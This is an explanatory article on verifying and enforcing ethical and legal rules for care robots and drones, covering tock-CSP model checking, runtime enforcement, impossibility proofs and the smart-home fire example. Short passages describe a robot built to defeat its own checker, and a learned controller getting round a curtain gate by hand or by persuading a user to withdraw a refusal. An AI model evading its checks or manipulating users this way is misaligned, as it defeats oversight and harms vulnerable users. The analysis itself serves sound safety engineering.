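*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) puts the robot's design and its rules into the same notation. Engineers draw the robot's control software in RoboChart, a diagram language with states, transitions and deadlines. Software translates the diagram and the SLEEC rules into tock-CSP. CSP (communicating sequential processes) describes a system by the events it can take part in and the orders in which those events can occur. The "tock" is an event that marks the passing of one unit of time, such as a second or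 a minute. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents the software that automates these steps.

In tock-CSP, the original ALMI fall rule becomes a process that repeats four steps:

1. Wait until a person is on the floor. Until then, allow calls at any time.
2. Check at once whether the person assents to a call.
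3. If they do, allow at most four tocks before the call. If they don't, let four tocks pass without a call.
4. Go back to step 1.

A trace is the list of events in a run. The design conforms to the rule if

for every trace of the design, the rule has a trace with the same relevant events, the same timing and the same readings

Only the events a rule mentions are relevant to it. The robot may do anything else in the meantime, so stirring the pasta neither satisfies nor breaks the fall rule. FDR, a model checker for CSP, searches for a trace of the design that the rule does not allow. It checks one rule at a time, so a design follows a whole rule set if it passes every check.

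The test is weak for duties without a deadline. If a rule requires an alarm but sets no time limit, the rule's process allows any number of tocks before the alarm, so a robot that never sounds it still conforms.

### An emergency call that comes too late

The ALMI design that finishes its current task before turning to an emergency fails the test. Calinescu and colleagues print the checker's trace, in which three tocks pass between the fall and the moment the robot stops fetching ingredients, and two more pass before the user agrees and the robot calls. The trace also contains one tock before the fall, which does not count towards the limit.

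The robot must call before the fifth tock. In this run it has not called by then, so it breaks the rule before it knows whether the user assents. Saving one minute would fix this run, but the engineers need a design in which no run takes more than four minutes. If the user had refused help, the same delay would not have broken the rule, because the rule then bans a call for four minutes.

The interval between tocks also affects the result. If tocks are a minute apart and the user falls just after one, the robot can let four tocks pass, wait most of a fifth minute, and still conform. Getir Yaman and colleagues' tool uses one-second intervals, which reduce this error to less than a second but give the checker far more states to search.

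### A firefighting drone and a dressing robot

Getir Yaman and colleagues tried the method on two designs. One was a drone that films a warehouse, reports fires and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. The other was a robot that helps a user dress at home and calls support after a fall. Five specialists, with backgrounds in law, ethics, psychology and engineering, wrote most of the rules, and the researchers added the rest.

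| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the specialists | 13 | 14 |
| Rules from the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Rules left after removing conflicts and redundancies | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |
| Computing time for the check | 14 seconds | 863 seconds for four of the rules |

The checker tested seven of the 25 rules that remained after the repairs. Few of the specialists' rules applied to the designs because they were written by people free to imagine capabilities that the robots lacked.

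The drone broke a rule about low batteries. When its battery is critical, it should fly home, unless somebody is nearby and the temperature is high, in which case it should sound its alarm. As designed, the drone flies home without checking again for people, so the engineers would have to change the design.

The design met the other drone rule only after the rule was changed. The original version banned the drone from flying home within five minutes of sounding its alarm. The checker found a run in which the drone sounded the alarm, its battery became critical one second later, and it flew home. The revised rule applies only when the battery is charged, and the same design satisfies it. The change is sensible, because a drone with an empty battery cannot stay in the air. But anyone who reports that a design now complies should also report whether the design or the rule changed.

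The dressing robot broke a rule about abandoned dressing. If the user gives up, the robot has two minutes to get their agreement to try again. If it fails, it must call support, provided the user assents. The rule forbids support calls for any reason during those two minutes. In the failing run, dressing had just stopped, but the user had also fallen and assented to a call, which the design requires within one minute. A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict.

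This is a bad outcome for someone who has fallen. As with ALMI's smoke and fall rules, the clash arises because two duties use the same event, here "support called". With separate events, the robot could have called about the fall immediately. Relaxing the deadline also appears to break the study's fall rule, which requires a call within a minute. The tool had found no conflict between the two rules, probably because the user could lift the ban by agreeing to try again, which someone who has just fallen is unlikely to do.

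The design passed the check against the fall rule, but the rule has a flaw. The rule requires the robot to call someone "unless" the user does not assent, "unless" there is an emergency. The researchers mean that the robot can call without assent in an emergency, but in their notation a final exception with no response attached cancels the whole rule, so a robot that never called anyone in an emergency would conform.

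The result for the curtain rule contradicts the description of the design. The checker reported that the design satisfied the rule, including the clause that opens the curtains for a highly distressed user. But Getir Yaman and colleagues describe a design that opens the curtains only if the user is neither underdressed nor highly distressed, and refuses otherwise.

### Enforcing rules while the robot works

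Engineers check a design before the robot goes into service. Runtime enforcement applies the rules while the robot operates, usually by checking each action it plans and blocking or replacing those that break a rule. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer that monitors the robot's situation instead of its planned actions.

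A monitor turns sensor data into conditions, such as "the room is too warm" when the temperature is 26 degrees or above. The enforcer passes these conditions to an abstract state machine, a formal model that updates stored values according to if-then rules, and gets back a list of obligations. An executor translates the obligations into tasks, which the robot's behaviour manager carries out instead of whatever it had planned.

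The test scenario is a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. If a patient asks for food between meals, the robot must explain why they cannot eat yet. If the patient's glucose is low, the robot must instead bring an approved snack and inform the nurse. The enforcer intervenes because it detects the request. If the robot planned to hand out biscuits without a request, the enforcer would intervene only if a rule's condition covered this.

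According to De Sanctis and colleagues, the enforcer is guaranteed to bring the robot back to acceptable behaviour only if the rule set is complete and the robot can carry out every obligation and does so. The robot must also first reach a stable state in which it can safely switch tasks.

In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the enforcer always produced the expected obligations. The tests simulated the robot's perception and actions, so they did not include sensor errors or failed movements. Obligations reached the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, with a maximum of 104 milliseconds. These times do not include the time the robot needs to act, which can be much longer. The ALMI robot took three minutes to abandon its ingredients.

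De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot. Their prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "call within four minutes".

The enforcer can also apply a faulty rule perfectly. The mealtime rule starts with a patient who is not ready to eat, and has three exceptions:

- By default, the robot reminds the patient to eat.
- If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently.
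- If they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs the nurse.
- If they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts the nurse.

In the formal version, each exception applies only if all the earlier ones hold. The robot therefore alerts the nurse about hypoglycaemia only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at the same risk gets a reminder to eat. Under Calinescu and colleagues' reading, the last exception that holds determines what the robot does, so the nurse would get the alert in both cases. The 750 tests could not reveal the problem because the expected answers were based on the same reading as the enforcer.

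### What a proof takes for granted

A tock-CSP check takes the robot's readings as given. The proof for the curtain rule therefore covers users whom the robot reads as undressed, who may not be the users who are actually undressed. If an undressed user asks for open curtains 100 times a year and the robot misreads her as dressed 2 per cent of the time, it will expose her about twice a year without breaking the verified rule.

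An engineer could include the user's real state in the model as a separate variable. The checker would then report that the robot sometimes exposes her, because one misreading is enough for a counterexample. A limit on how often this happens would be more useful, but it requires a model with probabilities and realistic error rates. Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities to their rule language.

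The outcomes of actions are uncertain too. In the dressing robot's design, support must answer the robot's call (the event "support called") within 60 seconds of the robot starting it. The proof assumes that the telephone connection meets this requirement. If the network is down, the robot breaks the rule even though its design passed the check. An "otherwise" clause can provide a fallback, such as sounding an alarm, but the fallback can also fail.

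The number of cases also limits what engineers can check. The 21 dressing rules form 210 pairs, of which 49 share an event and need checking for conflicts and redundancies. On a large server, these checks took up to 2,300 seconds. When the researchers made all the deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check did not finish within six hours. The readings can change at every tock, so with four yes-or-no readings, each extra tock adds as many as 16 combinations. Longer tocks would reduce the search but make the timing less exact.

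Runtime enforcement scales better because the enforcer evaluates only the current situation. De Sanctis and colleagues generated rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses and found that the state machine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. The running time averaged 15 milliseconds for a set of about 40 rules, which is similar in size to the largest set they compared with.

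### Why no checker works for every robot

In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, a Utrecht University report, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) prove that no observer can always tell whether a robot will obey the law or a code of ethics, even one who can read the robot's program and watch it operate.

The first proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer for every program. Suppose a robot that always behaves well also runs some other program in the background, 100 steps at a time. If that program ever stops, the robot switches to a mode in which it sometimes breaks the rules. The robot will therefore always behave well only if the background program never stops. An algorithm that could tell whether any given robot always behaves well would solve the halting problem, so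 no such algorithm exists.

This proof needs a robot with unlimited memory, since the background program may need more and more space. The second proof does not. Suppose a checker can predict, from a robot's program and its situation, whether the message it is about to send to another robot will be ethical. Then someone can build a robot that contains the checker and does the opposite of what it predicts:

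- If the checker predicts an ethical message, the robot sends an unethical one.
- If the checker predicts an unethical message, the robot sends an ethical one.

The checker is wrong in both cases. The argument applies even to a checker that is not an algorithm, as long as it always gives a definite answer and is practical enough for a robot to use. The argument also requires a situation in which the robot could send either kind of message. Care robots meet such situations, for example when one robot advises another whether to open the curtains on an undressed user.

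These results rule out a checker that works for all robots, but not proofs about a particular robot. The ALMI and drone designs do not run unknown programs in the background or consult their own checkers. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest restricting the programs that robots may run as one remedy, and a certifier could do this by accepting only designs small enough to model-check. A certifier can also answer "don't know" and reject the robot, which their definition of a checker does not allow.

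The second proof also depends on the checker having to predict the message. An enforcer that reads the finished message before the robot sends it does not need to predict it. The enforcer may still misjudge whether the message is ethical, but the robot can no longer defeat it by switching to a different message.

### Rules around a learned controller

General-purpose learned models now control robots, but engineers cannot draw one as a diagram with a manageable number of states. Dennis and Fisher accept that current methods may be unable to formally verify purely learned ethical reasoning, and suggest testing it instead. De Sanctis and colleagues allow a learned system inside their enforcer, but did not test that arrangement.

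Engineers can still prove some properties without assuming anything about the learned model. They treat the model as a process that may attempt any action at any time, and prove that a separate, simple program between the model and the motors stops forbidden actions.

| Property | Can it survive? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not open the curtains when its sensors report an undressed, calm user. | Yes | The curtain motor accepts commands only from the gate. |
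| The robot places an emergency call within four minutes of detecting a fall. | Yes | A separate program can make the call without the learned model. |
| The robot brings a dressing gown within two minutes. | No | The learned model has to find, grasp and carry it. |
| The robot acts in order to keep the user safe. | No | Engineers would need explicit goals to inspect, as in a BDI agent. |

The first two are guarantees about particular devices. A gate on the curtain motor does not stop the robot's arm from pulling the curtains open by hand. To prevent that, the gate would have to recognise from a series of small movements that the robot is opening the curtains, which is much harder than blocking a single command. The model might also persuade the user to withdraw a refusal, which no rule about curtains or calls would detect.

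The gate also needs inputs that do not come from the model it controls. If the same model decides whether the user is dressed and whether to open the curtains, one mistake can make the robot choose wrongly and the gate fail to stop it. A switch that a carer sets at the start of dressing would be cruder but would not depend on the model.

Which component carries out the obligations also matters. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer sends them to the robot's behaviour manager. If the learned model acts as the behaviour manager, nobody can prove the assumption that the robot fulfils its obligations. A designer could keep the emergency call out of the model's control, but not a task such as helping a patient back to bed.

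Calinescu and colleagues propose also using the rules in training, with situations labelled as compliant or non-compliant. This may make violations rarer, so the gate intervenes less often, but it does not guarantee compliance. Keeping the rules separate at runtime also lets a team change them without retraining the model, for example when a user withdraws consent.

### The house that would not evacuate

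None of these methods shows that the rules are right. Dennis and Fisher's smart home, which would not evacuate its occupants during a fire at night, shows how an error can survive in a model of a few lines. The model describes what causes what:

lights on := turn on lights

people can see := lights on or daylight

people leave := evacuation attempt and people can see

people safe := people leave or no danger

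The only values here are −1 for the lights being on and +10 for people's safety, so everything else counts as 0. Each action also has a listed intention: turning on the lights is intended to make the lights be on, and an evacuation attempt to make people leave.

The principle of double effect permits an action only if it meets five conditions. The table shows how they apply to turning on the lights and to evacuating, first in the printed model and then after the repair that Dennis and Fisher favour. This repair moves the −1 from the lights to a further effect, the use of resources.

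| Condition | Printed model | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad. | Met | Met |
| No intended consequence is bad. | Fails: the lights being on is intended and has a value of −1. | Met: its value is now 0. |
| At least one intended consequence is good. | Fails: the values are −1 and 0. | Fails: both values are 0. |
| No bad consequence is a means to a good one. | Fails: people get out only because the lights are on. | Met: the use of resources does not help anyone get out. |
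| The total value is positive. | Met: 10 − 1 = 9 | Met: 10 − 1 = 9 |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure only to the fourth condition. The second and third conditions also fail, and the repair does not fix the third. The model lists people leaving the house as an intended consequence, but not their safety, and it gives leaving no value of its own. For the same reason, the printed model forbids evacuation even in daylight, when nobody needs the lights. Dennis and Fisher call this model simplified, so their full model may have given leaving a positive value.

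Adding "people safe" to the intended consequences of an evacuation attempt would meet the third condition. However, the printed formula for the second condition requires every intended consequence to have a value above 0, while the description in words also allows 0. To satisfy the formula, the designers would also have to remove "lights on" and "people leave" from the intended consequences or give them positive values.

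The printed model does not permit the house to do nothing either. Doing nothing has no good intended consequence, and its total value is 0, but the fifth condition requires more than 0. Turning on the lights without evacuating is not permitted, and neither is evacuating in the dark. Since no option is permitted, the principle gives the house no guidance, and the house's behaviour depends on whatever default the programmers chose.

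The favoured repair is reasonable if the bad consequence is the electricity bill, which arrives after the lights have been on. It is less convincing if the bad consequence is the use of electricity, because the lamps need electricity to shine, so using it is a means to the evacuation. The designer has to choose which of the two to model as the bad consequence, and that choice determines whether evacuating the burning house is permitted.

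The same repair could also excuse serious wrongs. Suppose a robot locks a confused user in her bedroom so that she cannot fall on the stairs. A designer could give "door locked" a value of 0 and treat her loss of freedom as a further effect. The fourth condition would then permit the lock, even though the robot keeps her safe by depriving her of freedom. A team that repairs a model this way should therefore test the repair on cases where the principle ought to forbid an action, as well as on the case that went wrong.

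Dennis and Fisher recommend checking specific scenarios for which people already know the right answer. For example, they tried to verify that the smart home always evacuates during a fire, whatever the time of day. Similar checks would catch two other faults described above if someone specified that a robot must call for help in an emergency and must alert a nurse about hypoglycaemia even if the patient is asleep. As with missing exceptions, these checks can catch only faults in scenarios that somebody has thought of.

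They also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could repeat standard scenarios during operation and report any result that conflicts with ordinary ethics. If a smart home learned that its owner hated wasting electricity, this check could reveal that it would no longer turn on the lights in a fire. But the check might also flag a robot that had correctly learned that its user does not want anyone called after a minor fall, so a person would have to decide whether each reported result was a fault.
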